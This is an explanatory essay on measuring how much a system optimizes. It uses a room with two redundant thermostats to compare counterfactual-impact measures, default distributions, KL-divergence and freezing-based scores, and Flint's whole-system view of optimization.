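# Strong controllers whose removal changes little because their targets are redundantly secured

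## The problem, with a room that has two thermostats

A controller is a system that senses a variable and acts to bring it into a target range or keep it there. Its target is the outcome, or range of outcomes, that it tends to bring about. The thermostat is the standard example. In *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, Weinberger (2025) uses devices such as thermostats and car cruise control as a starting point for modelling how organisms regulate body temperature and blood pressure.

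Several writers have tried to measure how much a system optimizes, meaning roughly how far it pushes the world towards outcomes that rank high in some preference ordering. One natural method compares the world with the system to the world without it. This method works poorly for controllers that have good backups. Such a controller hits its target every time, but removing it changes almost nothing because something else would have secured the same result.

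The target is usually a range rather than a single value. Weinberger argues that even the classic regulators do not hold anything constant. The Watt governor, which regulated the speed of steam engines, must let the engine run a little slower under a heavier load, because only a change in speed can make the governor admit more steam. A thermostat likewise switches the heating on only after the room has cooled somewhat.

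### The room

Suppose a room has a target band of 19 to 21 °C on a cold evening. With no heating control, the room ends the evening in the band with probability 1/1024, perhaps because of a freak warm wind. With the main thermostat, it always ends in the band. A standby thermostat does nothing while the main one works, but if the main one were removed, the standby would succeed with probability *r* = 0.99.

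| Thermostats in the room | Probability of ending in the band |
| --- | --- |
| Main and standby | 1 |
| Main only | 1 |
| Standby only | 0.99 |
| Neither | 1/1024, or about 0.001 |

A removal test compares the outcome with a controller present to the outcome with it absent, while everything else stays free to respond. The difference is the controller's counterfactual impact, which is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 for the main thermostat and zero for the standby. An investigator who removed only one thermostat at a time might conclude that heating control hardly matters in this room.

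Joint removal corrects that impression by removing a controller together with everything that would secure its target in its place. Here, that means taking both thermostats off the wall. The probability of a warm room then drops from 1 to 1/1024, or by about 0.999. The drops from removing each thermostat alone add up to about a hundredth of that.

The result of a removal test depends a good deal on whether everything else is free to respond and on how long one waits. Weinberger's simplest example is a bathtub with the tap running. If someone opens the drain wider, water leaves faster at first. But the level then falls, which lowers the pressure at the drain until the outflow again equals the inflow. The wider drain therefore changes the outflow after one minute but not after ten. Similarly, the room may cool a little in the first minutes after the main thermostat is removed, but by the end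 of the evening the standby has almost always made up the loss.

### What to compare the warm room with

Measuring how much a thermostat has achieved requires a baseline, which is a set of possible outcomes and their probabilities. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposed a measure that much of the later discussion starts from. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the baseline probability of an outcome at least as preferred as the one reached. The unit is bits of optimization, and each further bit means that the baseline probability was half as large. If eight outcomes are equally likely and a system reaches the second best, the probability of an outcome at least that good is 2/8, or 1/4, so the system gets 2 bits. The warm room gets 10 bits, since 1/1024 is (1/2)^10.

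Yudkowsky meant the probability of the outcome "in the absence of optimization". *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of this measure and some rivals, treats the baseline as what one would expect if one did not act, or took some default action. A comment beneath it gives an example similar to this one, in which a room would have a 1/2048 chance of being tidy if nobody put a tidying robot in it. If the robot goes in and the room ends up tidy, the robot is credited with 11 bits. The commenter adds that anyone who dislikes talk of imaginary worlds can instead run an experiment twice from the same mess, once with the robot and once without it.

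That experiment is a removal test. It works well for the robot because nothing else was going to tidy up, so removing the robot removes all the tidying. In the room with two thermostats, removing the main one still leaves the other to control the heating. The probability of a warm room is then 0.99, and against that baseline the warm room is worth about 0.0145 bits. Against a baseline with no heating control at all, it is worth 10 bits.

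Many descriptions of the baseline do not specify whether it is like the room with a working standby thermostat or the room with bare walls. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) defines an optimizer with an adjustable amount of power, and stipulates that at zero power the probabilities of the outcomes stay as they were at the start. But those starting probabilities could be those of a room with a working standby. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) collects baselines from earlier work, including an agent that takes a "no-op", an action that does nothing, and a situation with no optimization at all. Kosoy proposed in 2021 to use the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human. This baseline includes a replacement that may be quite competent, so it is closer to the room with the standby.

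Joint removal has its own difficulty because someone has to list the backups and decide where the list stops. The standby obviously belongs on the list, but it is less clear whether a neighbour with a spare electric heater does.

### Kinds of backup

Backups differ in the disturbances they can handle. In duplicate redundancy, two controllers handle exactly the same disturbances. The room is an example, because the standby copes with all the same weather as the main thermostat. The missing hundredth comes from the standby's own unreliability, perhaps a relay that sticks one evening in a hundred. In overlapping redundancy, both controllers can handle some disturbances, but each also handles some that the other cannot. If the main thermostat ran an electric radiator and the standby ran a gas fire, both could deal with frost, but only the gas fire would work during a power cut, and only the radiator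 would work if the gas supply failed. Removing the main thermostat on an ordinary frosty evening would not reveal which kind of redundancy the room had.

An example in Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) has much the same structure. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley, and a robot stands by with the goal of getting it there. On a smooth slope the robot makes no difference. Put a barrier across the slope, and the ball needs the robot to get past it. Cut the robot's wires, and gravity still brings the ball down a smooth slope. (Gravity senses nothing, so it is not a controller in the present sense, but it secures the target all the same.)

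Backups also differ in when they act. Some run all the time. Woodward's *Thermostat For High-Altitude Atmospheric Sampler is Fault-Tolerant* describes a heater circuit with four transistor switches, though one would do in theory. The four are arranged so that the heater keeps running even if one fails open and another fails shorted.

A standby acts only if the main controller fails. *Thermal Design of NEAR* (Ercol and Krein, 1998) describes heaters paired this way on a spacecraft bound for an asteroid. The designers gave the heater circuits spares and offset the thermostats so that a main heater and its spare would never run together. The battery's main heater switches on at 1 °C and its spare at 0 °C, and both switch off at 5 °C. While the main heater works, the battery should never get cold enough to trigger the spare. If the main heater were gone, the battery would cool by one more degree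 before the spare switched on.

The command and data handling electronics have a much wider gap, with the main heater switching on at 0 °C and the spare only at −15 °C. In cold enough conditions, removing the main heater would lower their temperature by about 15 degrees. A test that recorded only whether the electronics stayed within their working range, which for the spacecraft's general equipment is −29 to +55 °C, would not detect the change.

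The room's standby thermostat is one of these spares. Philosophers call this pattern preemption, in which one cause produces an effect and stops another that would otherwise have produced it.

Some replacements do not exist until after the removal. Suppose the room had no standby thermostat, but its tenant would buy a new one the next morning. A removal test that lasted one evening would almost certainly end with a cold room, and so with a large counterfactual impact, but a test that lasted a month would end with a warm room.

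Various kinds of redundancy also occur outside domestic heating. In Woodward's circuit, if the main control loop fails and the wall of the heated probe passes 110 °C, an override takes over and provides worse but still useful control. In a body, homeostasis (keeping a quantity such as blood pressure within a range) may involve several mechanisms, so that the rest can compensate for the loss of one. In a competitive market, a bakery may reliably supply a town with bread and still leave no gap when it closes, because its rivals bake more or a new bakery opens.

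### Why the case matters

The main thermostat brings the room into a narrow temperature band every cold evening, but it raises the probability of a warm room by only one percentage point. It therefore optimizes strongly if optimization means reliable targeting, but barely optimizes if optimization means the difference a system makes.

Differences matter because simply counting how many outcomes are worse than the actual one can give a system credit for something that was going to happen anyway. Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined a list of outcomes with "the laws of physics continue unbroken" at the top and an enormous number of ways those laws might break below it. Anything that ranked outcomes in this order would look like a superb optimizer by that count.

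But differences are awkward too. The main thermostat's counterfactual impact is 1 − *r*, so if someone secretly cuts the standby's wire before the evening starts, *r* falls to 1/1024 and the impact jumps from 0.01 to about 0.999. The main thermostat still senses the same temperatures and switches the heating at the same moments. It seems odd that how much it optimizes should depend so heavily on a standby that never switches on.

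Reliable targeting is not a simple criterion either. If a room is warm every evening anyway, a painted wooden box on its wall will also be in a warm room every evening. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a related problem for attempts to infer a system's goals from its behaviour. When a mouse wanders about a grid that contains no cheese, we can't distinguish random wandering from pursuing cheese, and without further qualification any agent counts as directed towards anything outside its influence. So a defender of reliable targeting has to say what the thermostat does that the painted box does not. A single removal can't show this when there is a perfect standby on the wall, because the room would end up just as warm without the thermostat as without the box.

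The converse also occurs. Flint points out that moving one of the rolling balls on a billiard table is likely to change where they all come to rest, even though the table doesn't tend towards any particular set of configurations.

There are four main views of what the main thermostat is doing. The first is that optimization is the difference an optimizer makes, so a thermostat with a good standby does very little. The second, Flint's, is that the room and both thermostats together make up the system that optimizes, and that it is a mistake to look for the part that does the optimizing. The third is that the main thermostat caused the warm room because it switched the heating on, regardless of what the standby would have done. The fourth is that control lies in how a system would respond if conditions were different, so the thermostat controls the temperature because it would run the heating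 longer on a colder night and less on a milder one, even if something else might have done the same.

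## The first view: optimization is the difference an optimizer makes

On the first view, the main thermostat optimizes only as much as it changes the chance of a warm room. If the standby works on 99 cold evenings in 100, the main thermostat optimizes very little, and defenders of the view accept this result.

Their case is about credit. If a landlord pays for the main thermostat's upkeep while the standby is in place, the money buys one extra warm evening in a hundred, and it would be odd to credit the thermostat with the other 99. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes a similar point about wealth. Someone who turns $1,000 into $1,000,000 seems to deserve more credit for optimizing than someone who started with $1,000,000 and did nothing, though both end up with the same amount. The tidying robot's 11 bits depend on the same kind of comparison, and if a cleaner had been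 about to tidy the room anyway, the robot would be credited with almost none.

The robot's 11 bits come from the 1/2048 chance of a tidy room without it. Someone who understood the robot completely would expect a tidy room, but would still give the robot 11 bits if they accepted that chance. This answers the worry that the view makes optimization depend on ignorance about the robot. The number does depend on the observer's estimate of what would happen without the robot, and an observer who revised the chance down to 1/4096 would give it 12 bits.

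### From counting outcomes to a default distribution

*Measuring Optimization Power* introduces Yudkowsky's measure in its simplest form, which gives every possible outcome the same weight. The baseline probability is then the share of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one reached. This share can be tiny, so the measure uses a logarithm to keep the numbers manageable. Yudkowsky notes that it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

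Yudkowsky also allowed for unequal weights, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use them throughout *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. Their baseline is a default distribution, the probability of each outcome if one does not act. A controller may lead to different outcomes on different occasions, so they score an action by its average number of bits, weighting each outcome by its probability given the action.

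With such a baseline, the measure looks much like a removal test. The short summary of Yudkowsky's post reproduced in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* describes an optimization process as more powerful the less likely its goals would be to come about "if that process were not present". This is why the main thermostat scores 10 bits on an otherwise bare wall and 0.0145 bits beside the standby.

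Yudkowsky links these bits to evidence. An outcome that would be very improbable without an optimizer is a strong sign that there is one. A warm room is 1,024 times as probable with the main thermostat as with bare walls, a factor of 2^10, or 10 bits. With the standby on the wall, a warm room is about 1.01 times as probable with the main thermostat as without it, so a visitor who felt the warmth would learn almost nothing about whether the main thermostat was still there.

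Bits and evidence match exactly here because the main thermostat never fails and there are only two outcomes, but they do not match in general. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagines knowing in advance that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though an outcome that good had only a 1/1024 chance of happening without one.

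### Scoring zero for no improvement

A measure of the difference an optimizer makes should assign zero to something that makes no difference. The averaged version of Yudkowsky's measure does not guarantee this.

If the painted wooden box replaces the main thermostat and the standby stays in place, the room ends up warm with probability 0.99, exactly as it would without the box. Against this default, a warm room scores 0.0145 bits. A cold room scores zero, because every outcome is at least as good as a cold room. The box's average is 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.0144 bits. The working thermostat averages 0.0145 bits, so the measure barely distinguishes it from the box when the backup is good.

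MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel rule this out in a second post, *Optimisation Measures* (2023). They assume preferences take the form of a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. An action's expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. Two of their requirements are that an action must score zero if it leaves expected utility at its default level, and that higher expected utility must always mean a higher score.

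Yudkowsky's measure also fails the second requirement. The counterexample has three outcomes that are equally likely by default, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action always gets the middle outcome, for an expected utility of 3 and a score of 0.58 bits. Another gets the worst outcome half the time and the best half the time. Its expected utility is lower, at 2, but it scores higher, at 0.79 bits.

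They have four more formal requirements:

- The score should change smoothly as the probabilities and utilities change.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number should leave the score alone.
- Adding the same number to every utility should leave it alone too.
- If a coin toss decides between two actions, the score of the whole arrangement should be the average of the two actions' scores.

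The two about rescaling are there because utilities, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, have no natural zero or unit. Alex Altair, who has been developing a general theory of optimization, once tentatively suggested a measure that in this setting becomes the gain in expected utility divided by the absolute value of the default expected utility. If a warm room has utility 1 and a cold one 0, the main thermostat with its standby scores 0.01/0.99, or about 0.01. If the utilities are instead 101 and 100, which represent the same preferences, it scores about 0.0001.

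There was also an informal requirement, that the measure be "interesting and not weird". MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel prove that any measure that meets the six formal requirements is just expected utility, rescaled so that the default scores zero, and they don't find that very interesting. In the room, one such measure is the gain in the probability of a warm evening, which is the counterfactual impact from the removal test. It is 0.01 with the standby and about 0.999 without it. The theorem will disappoint anyone who hoped for an analogue of information theory, but it fits the first view fairly well, since general requirements for a measure of optimization lead back to the difference that the optimizer makes.

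### The least disturbance that would have done

Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that meets all six formal requirements except the one about coin tosses. Given some way to measure how much an action disturbs the world, for better or worse, the amount of optimization is the smallest disturbance that would have produced a result at least as good as the actual one. If a thermostat warmed the room and also knocked the books off the shelves, the fallen books would not raise its score, because a smaller disturbance would have made the room just as warm. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel add a negative score for actions that make things worse, equal in size to the smallest disturbance that would restore a result as good as the default.

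They measure disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to express how far one probability distribution is from another. For a new distribution *q* and a default *p*, the divergence is the average of log₂(*q*/*p*) over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities in *q*. It is zero if the two distributions are the same.

With the main thermostat working, the room is certain to be warm. Anything less than certainty would be worse, so the least disturbance that does as well raises the probability of a warm room from its default to 1. The cold outcome then has probability zero under *q* and drops out of the average, leaving minus the base-2 logarithm of the default probability of a warm room. This is 10 bits if that probability is 1/1024 and 0.0145 bits if it is 0.99.

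The finite figures require the new distribution to come first in the divergence. *Optimisation Measures* puts the default first and averages over it. In that order, the divergence is infinite for any controller that never fails, with or without a standby, because a cold room has some probability under the default and none under the thermostat.

| Measure | Main thermostat, no standby | Main thermostat, with standby | Painted box, with standby |
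| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky's, averaged | 10 bits | 0.0145 bits | 0.0144 bits |
| Garrabrant's, new distribution first | 10 bits | 0.0145 bits | 0 bits |
| Gain in probability | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0 |

Garrabrant's measure gives the painted box a score of zero, which is an improvement, but it has a drawback with unreliable controllers. Suppose there is no standby, and a coin toss each evening decides whether the main thermostat or the painted box goes on the wall. The average of their scores is 5 bits, but Garrabrant's measure gives about 4.0, so it can't be treated as an average of the amounts of optimization on particular evenings. This hardly matters for the thermostat with a standby, since all three measures put it close to zero.

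### Freezing the controller instead of removing it

Taking a thermostat off the wall removes both the heat it provides and its response to the weather. A measure for causal networks separates these effects by leaving the controller in place but holding its behaviour constant.

A causal network is a set of quantities in which some depend on others, such as the outdoor temperature, the heater's output and the room temperature. To calculate the score, we nudge the outdoor temperature slightly and record how far the room temperature moves. We then repeat the nudge while holding the heater's output at what it would have been without the nudge. Dividing the first movement by the second gives a ratio, and the score is minus the logarithm of its absolute value. A positive score means the controller's response shrank the effect of the nudge, and a negative score means it amplified the effect. The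 original definition uses natural logarithms, but base 2 makes the results easier to compare with the ones above.

A proportional controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation it senses. Suppose a cold draught would lower the temperature by *d* if nothing responded. A controller with a gain of 99 pushes back with 99 times the remaining deviation *x*, so *x* = *d* − 99*x*, which gives *x* = *d*/100. With the controller frozen, the deviation is *d*. The ratio of the two deviations is 1/100, so the controller gets log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits.

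If a second controller with the same gain runs all the time alongside the first, then *x* = *d* − 99*x* − 99*x*, so *x* = *d*/199. Freezing either controller raises the deviation only to *d*/100. The ratio of the first deviation to the second is 100/199, so each controller gets only log₂ 1.99, or about 0.99 bits. Freezing both gives log₂ 199, or about 7.64 bits, while the two separate scores add up to less than 2 bits.

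With two equal controllers, neither can reach 1 bit, however high their gain, because freezing one always increases the deviation by less than a factor of two. With three, the limit is about 0.58 bits each. So duplicates that run all the time cause much the same problem for freezing as for removal.

A standby need not lower the main controller's score, because the definition uses the limit of ever smaller nudges, and a small enough nudge would not trigger the standby. Suppose the main controller holds the room at 20 °C and the standby starts only below 19 °C. If the main controller is frozen and a draught cools the room by a hundredth of a degree, the standby stays off, and the main controller gets its full 6.64 bits, as if it were alone. A controller with a standby therefore scores higher under freezing than under removal, but only because freezing considers disturbances too small to trigger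 the standby.

It also gives some results that a removal test would not. In simulations of a thermostat with limited power, the score stayed at zero while the thermostat ran at full power. A slightly different starting temperature would not have changed the thermostat's output, so freezing that output made no difference, whereas removing a heater running at full power makes a large one. The score became positive only when the temperature came close to the set point and the thermostat began to adjust its output.

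Another simulation used the Lorenz equations, three linked equations known for producing chaos, with settings at which all three variables settle to zero. One variable's score for its influence on the other two was still negative. On this measure, a system can settle reliably into one state without its parts controlling one another.

### Counting every outcome equally

The standby affects Yudkowsky's measure only through the default distribution, so one could restore the thermostat's bits by dropping the default and returning to a plain count.

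Suppose the room could end the evening anywhere between −21 and 43 °C, a range of 32 two-degree bands. The target is the band from 19 to 21 °C, and the other 31 are equally bad. A room that ends in the target band scores log₂ 32, or 5 bits, whether or not there is a standby on the wall.

But those bits could equally be credited to the idle standby, the painted box, or a cat asleep on the sofa. Altair's *Draft introduction to optimization* (2023) treats how optimized a state is as a fixed feature of that state, regardless of what it will lead to, so the 5 bits belong to the warm room. Deciding between the main thermostat and everything else in the room requires a further fact about what each one did, and defenders of the first view will say that the relevant fact is what would have happened without it.

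The count also depends on assumptions. If the list of outcomes runs up to 107 °C instead of 43 °C, there are 64 bands and the warm room scores one bit higher, though nobody thought the room might get that hot. The commenter who invented the example about the laws of physics argues that any measure of optimization needs a default, and that people who try to avoid one end up using an equivalent "while pretending it is 'objective'". The count does this, since dividing by the number of bands is the same as giving each of the original 32 bands a probability of 1/32.

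### Choosing the default

If a default is unavoidable, someone has to choose it, and another commenter on the same post thinks this is basically the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a sensible default makes tacos less likely in the desert. But the measure was supposed to show which tasks are easy and which are hard, and we seem to need most of that knowledge already to work out what tends to happen by default.

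Altair largely concedes the point in the draft. Altair imagines space probes that land on a cloudy planet and roll to the bottom of a crater. Their clustering would surprise someone who expected them to stay near where they landed, but not someone who knew about the crater. For a rocket that carries samples back to Earth, the default could spread probability evenly over the whole region of space between the planets, over all outcomes that release the same amount of energy, or only over orbits that pass through the launch site. Altair concludes that the right choice depends on what one wants to measure against.

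Altair has also sketched a measure called "counterfactual optimization". It takes the bits of the final state minus the bits of the starting state, then subtracts a baseline, which is the average of that difference over a chosen set of starting states. This removes credit for improvement that the system tends to show anyway.

Suppose every evening in the room starts cold, which is worth 0 bits, and a warm ending is worth 10. If both thermostats are on the wall in every starting state, the average gain is 10 bits, so an evening with both thermostats scores 0. If the main thermostat is missing from half of the starting states, the average gain is 9.95 bits and the same evening scores 0.05. If both thermostats are missing from half of them, it scores about 5. Averaging is reasonable, but the score depends almost entirely on which starting states are included.

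A related objection is that constructing the baseline may require identifying the optimizer first. A comment under *Optimisation Measures* quotes a passage from Demski's *Meaning & Agency* (2023) about a friend who drives a visitor to the airport. The visitor cannot predict the turns but is confident of arriving. A baseline in which the friend turns at random at each junction doesn't match the visitor's actual beliefs, in which the friend arrives in good time whichever turns come up, because the friend is competent and wants to get there. To construct the baseline, the visitor has to forget that the friend is an agent while remembering everything else. Demski suspects that a general procedure for doing this would need to detect agents first, and so regards the measure as more of a check on agents already found than a way of finding them.

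The same problem arises with the thermostats. We get 0.0145 bits if we forget the main thermostat but remember the standby, and 10 bits if we forget both. Yudkowsky describes a similar effect in people's judgments of machines. Human judges take their own abilities for granted, which in effect puts a competent replacement into the baseline. They therefore give a machine little credit for a solution that looks obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could never have found it.

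Defenders of the first view can reply that none of this is a defect if the purpose is to measure useful change. In an exchange under *Optimisation Measures*, a reader who wants to maximize income compares taking a menial job with robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. The job pays more, but the reader asks why the robbery should count as less optimization when it is surely harder to pull off. The reply is that perhaps "we only want to credit useful optimisation", and a difficult robbery that brings in little money is not very useful. By the same reasoning, keeping a room warm deserves little credit if the room would have been warm anyway. The landlord should compare the room with and without the main thermostat to learn what that thermostat adds, and remove both thermostats to learn what heating control adds.

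This answers the objection that the default is arbitrary, at least for people who know what decision they face, but it doesn't determine how much of the joint effect belongs to each controller. If the standby were perfect, removing either thermostat alone would change nothing, so each would be credited with zero bits, even though removing both would lose 10. A landlord choosing what to buy may not care how those 10 bits are divided, but someone who wants to know which device was heating the room needs something other than a comparison of final temperatures.

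## The second view: the whole system optimizes, not one part of it

*The ground of optimization* treats the whole physical system as the unit of analysis, so Flint wouldn't try to divide the warm room's 10 bits between the two thermostats. The system here is the air, the walls, the heaters and both thermostats. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed on the way. In the room, the targets are all the states between 19 and 21 °C, and the basin also includes the colder states from which the heating can still bring the temperature back up.

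Yudkowsky's measure depends on how improbable the final state was. Flint looks mainly at robustness, meaning how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb and how large they can be. On this view, taking the main thermostat off the wall is another disturbance. If the standby keeps the room warm, that shows the room is robust, even though the same result gave the main thermostat a low score on the first view.

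Repairs can also contribute to a system's robustness. One of Flint's examples is a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone enters at night and removes some walls, the builders replace them the next day and still finish the right house. The tenant who would buy a new thermostat in the morning makes the room more robust in the same way, as long as the tenant is part of the system and the observer allows enough time for the replacement.

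### The ball, the valley and the robot

Gravity alone brings Flint's ball down a smooth slope, but Flint still thinks the valley with the robot optimizes more strongly than the valley alone, because the robot can get the ball past obstacles that gravity can't.

Suppose there are ten possible disturbances. Gravity alone brings the ball to the bottom under two of them, when someone moves the ball to another spot in the valley or shoves it as it rolls. The robot can get the ball to the bottom under those two and seven more, such as a barrier across the slope or a ball that someone has cut into a cube. Neither can do so under the tenth, in which someone throws the ball out of the valley. Removing the robot therefore reduces the number of disturbances under which the ball reaches the bottom from nine to two.

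This is still a removal test, repeated under ten conditions, and it gives every disturbance the same weight, however rare. If 999 runs in 1,000 are undisturbed and a barrier appears in the other one, removing the robot changes the outcome once in 1,000 runs. A defender of the first view would say that the robot's counterfactual impact is 0.001. The count of seven measures how much the robot widens the range of conditions under which the ball reaches its target, while 0.001 is how often that extra range made a difference.

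This view also requires someone to choose a list of disturbances, much as the first view required someone to choose a default. Flint points out that the robot introduces new ways to fail. A single flipped sign in its code might make it carry the ball to the highest point of the valley, when gravity alone would have brought it to the lowest. If this error were added to the list as the eleventh disturbance, the ball would survive nine disturbances with the robot and three without it, so removing the robot would reduce the number survived by six.

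*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* gives an exact definition of Flint's idea of robustness in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. A pattern of cells is robust for a target, within a set of contexts, if the grid eventually reaches the target whichever of those contexts the pattern starts in. The ball in the valley corresponds to an "eater", a pattern that absorbs smaller moving patterns when they run into it, and the valley with a robot corresponds to an imaginary eater that walks around looking for things to absorb. The ten disturbances are a small set of contexts, but there is no agreed way to measure the size of such a set, so counting the disturbances equally is only one option.

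In the original count, the robot can handle every disturbance that gravity can. If the valley floor were flat and the robot had to push the ball the whole way, it would still manage nine out of ten. To make each handle something the other can't, we can replace the tenth disturbance with one that only gravity handles, such as someone cutting the robot's wires on a smooth slope. Together they now handle all ten. Removing the robot leaves seven unhandled, removing gravity's help leaves one, and removing both leaves all ten. The separate losses add up to only eight because the two disturbances that both can handle are still handled when either one is removed.

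With overlapping redundancy, a controller that seems idle under ordinary conditions can matter a great deal when we vary them. Some readers may resist the idea that the ball was optimizing anything before the robot arrived. In *Defining optimization*, on the Dovetail research group's wiki, Altair accepts that it was, and treats agents as the more interesting kind of optimizer.

### Two identical robots

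Now put a second robot, identical to the first, into the valley with the original ten disturbances.

| What acts on the ball | Disturbances survived, out of ten |
| --- | --- |
| Gravity | 2 |
| Gravity and one robot | 9 |
| Gravity and two identical robots | 9 |

Removing either robot alone does not worsen the outcome under any of the ten disturbances, but removing both worsens it under seven. Varying the disturbances has not revealed an effect of removing just one robot, because each robot can handle every disturbance on the list that the other can. Adding more barriers and odd-shaped balls to the list would not help either.

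*Networked buffering*, a paper on robustness in complex adaptive systems, uses biologists' terms for this difference: "redundancy" for identical parts with identical functions, and "degeneracy" for parts that do the same job only under some conditions. It adds that identical parts can replace one another after a failure, or increase output when demand rises. The second robot's value might therefore show if a ball were too heavy for one robot to get over a barrier, or if someone cut the first robot's wires.

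Suppose we add two disturbances to the list. In each, a barrier goes up and someone cuts the wires of one robot, the first robot in one case and the second in the other. With both robots, the ball now survives 11 of the 12 disturbances. With only one, it survives 10, because that robot has no backup if its wires are cut. Removing one robot therefore reduces the number of disturbances the ball survives by one, and removing both reduces it by nine.

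If the list includes faults in the robots themselves, no two separate robots are exact duplicates. But each robot then gets credit only for backing up the other. Likewise, the main thermostat has a small counterfactual impact only because it covers for the standby's failures.

Flint's definition is consistent with all of this because it describes the valley, not the individual robots. Under the original ten disturbances, a valley with two robots is no more robust than a valley with one. The difficulty arises only when someone wants to know what a particular robot is doing.

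### The tree and the liver

Flint often rejects that kind of question. Flint calls a system dualistic to the extent that we can separate the part that optimizes from the part it works on. The robot and the ball are at least separate objects. A tree is Flint's example of a system that doesn't divide this way.

Imagine a sealed region, 100 metres on each side, that contains soil, air and one tree, which tends to grow to its full size. The tree will keep growing if someone moves the soil, strips off some leaves or cuts off a branch, and Flint says it would even sprout a new trunk if someone cut it down at the base. Natural selection may explain how such a tree came to exist, but it isn't an object in the region that we could identify as the optimizer.

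Flint gives two reasons not to single out the tree's DNA as the optimizer. First, nearly every cell has its own copy, so altering the DNA in a few cells would probably not affect the tree's growth. Second, DNA can do nothing without the cell's machinery to make proteins and the rest of the tree to collect water and energy.

The first reason is weak evidence where backups are involved. If almost every cell holds a spare copy, altering a few copies would make little difference whether or not DNA was the engine, just as removing one of two identical robots makes no difference. The second reason doesn't depend on backups, and the argument relies on it more.

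Daniel Filan raised the liver example as a challenge to Yudkowsky's definition. A person working to make money would presumably earn nothing without a liver, so the liver makes an enormous difference to their bank balance. Yet it seems absurd to call the liver an optimizer of bank balances. Flint replies that the person and the surrounding economy together form an optimizing system, and that the liver is a necessary part of it, but that there is often no answer to whether a given part is doing the optimizing. We wouldn't ask whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting, or whether the fuel pump is what makes a car move. Flint suggests that we "dissolve the concept of an optimizer" and ask only about the overall system.

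Removal tests can mislead in opposite directions. Removing the liver ruins the person's income, even though the liver doesn't respond to the bank balance. Removing the main thermostat barely affects the room's temperature, even though the thermostat responds to it all evening. The size of the effect therefore doesn't prove whether a part is directed at the target.

But the room is much more like the robot and the ball than like the tree. We can easily tell the thermostats from the air they help to heat. Flint objects to the assumption that some part is "uniquely responsible", and with a good standby, neither thermostat is uniquely responsible for keeping the room warm. The question of what each one is doing may still have an answer.

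Flint also suggests that a highly dualistic system may be robust to disturbances of the thing it works on but fragile to disturbances of the engine. For example, a room with one thermostat copes with draughts but not with a broken thermostat. Adding a standby thermostat removes much of this fragility, yet the thermostats seem no harder to tell apart from the air than before, so fragility is at best a rough guide to where the engine is.

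### Looking for the optimizer

Altair agrees that an optimizing system need not contain an optimizer, but tries to say when it does. The wiki entry *Optimizer* proposes comparing two states of a system that differ only in one region. If only one state leads to optimization, this is good evidence that the optimization can be attributed to that region.

Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* describes how we might locate an optimizer in the Game of Life. We start with a board that optimizes strongly over some period, change a set of cells and run the board again. If the result is much worse, Altair thinks it reasonable to say that the optimizer is located in those cells.

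Sometimes there will be no such place. If something destroyed any particular square mile of the Earth's surface, Altair says, the biosphere would eventually fill it in again, and this would remain true until almost all life had gone. Altair concludes that evolution is a non-localized optimizer. (A trade that carries on while the people in it come and go raises a similar issue.)

The method can also wrongly identify cells as part of the optimizer. Changing some blank cells outside the optimizer might create a moving pattern that crosses the board and destroys it. Altair hopes that changing cells one at a time will avoid most of these cases, since creating such a pattern usually takes several changes.

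An investigator who changes one thing at a time can miss a backup, such as the standby thermostat. Testing larger groups of parts would reveal the backup, but it would also produce more false positives like the asteroid. For example, disabling the main thermostat and opening all the windows might also make the room cold, even though the windows are not part of the heating control.

Altair suggests that some kind of binary search might locate an optimizer efficiently. In a room with two thermostats, each with its own heater, the result would depend on where they are placed. An investigator might disable everything in the left half of the room, then restore it and disable everything in the right half. If one thermostat and its heater are on the left and the other pair is on the right, the room will almost always stay warm both times, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that the optimizer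 is spread throughout the room. If both pairs are on the same side, the investigator can keep narrowing the search until the next cut would separate them.

In *Optimizer*, Altair acknowledges the underlying problem, noting that one could construct cases in which changing any single part leaves the optimization intact but changing any larger collection of parts destroys it. Altair compares this to synergistic information, which several variables carry together but none carries alone. The room with two thermostats is nearly such a case. It has an optimizer in two places, while the biosphere has one almost everywhere, and we can tell the two systems apart by how much of each we must remove before it misses its target.

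### Which part to repair, credit or stop

The main objection to the second view is that people usually ask which part is optimizing because they need to act on the answer, and knowing that the room as a whole is robust doesn't help them choose between two devices. A repairer has to decide which device to open, an owner may want to know which one was worth having, and someone who wants to stop the heating has to switch something off. *Discovering Agents* (2022) calls Flint's proposal insightful but notes that it leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent.

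A defender of the view can reply that these are separate questions, and that we can answer each by working out how the whole room would behave if some of its parts were different.

This reply works best when the goal is to stop the heating. Someone who decided that the main thermostat was the real optimizer and switched it off would usually still have a warm room. They need to find the smallest group of parts whose joint removal lets the room go cold, which here is both thermostats.

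The same goes for changing the target. Flint's retargetability measures whether a tiny change to a system can redirect it to a different target. If both thermostats switch on heat below a set temperature, turning up either dial is enough to make the room warmer, but making it cooler requires turning down both. Redirecting a tree would be far harder because it would mean altering the genes in all its cells at once.

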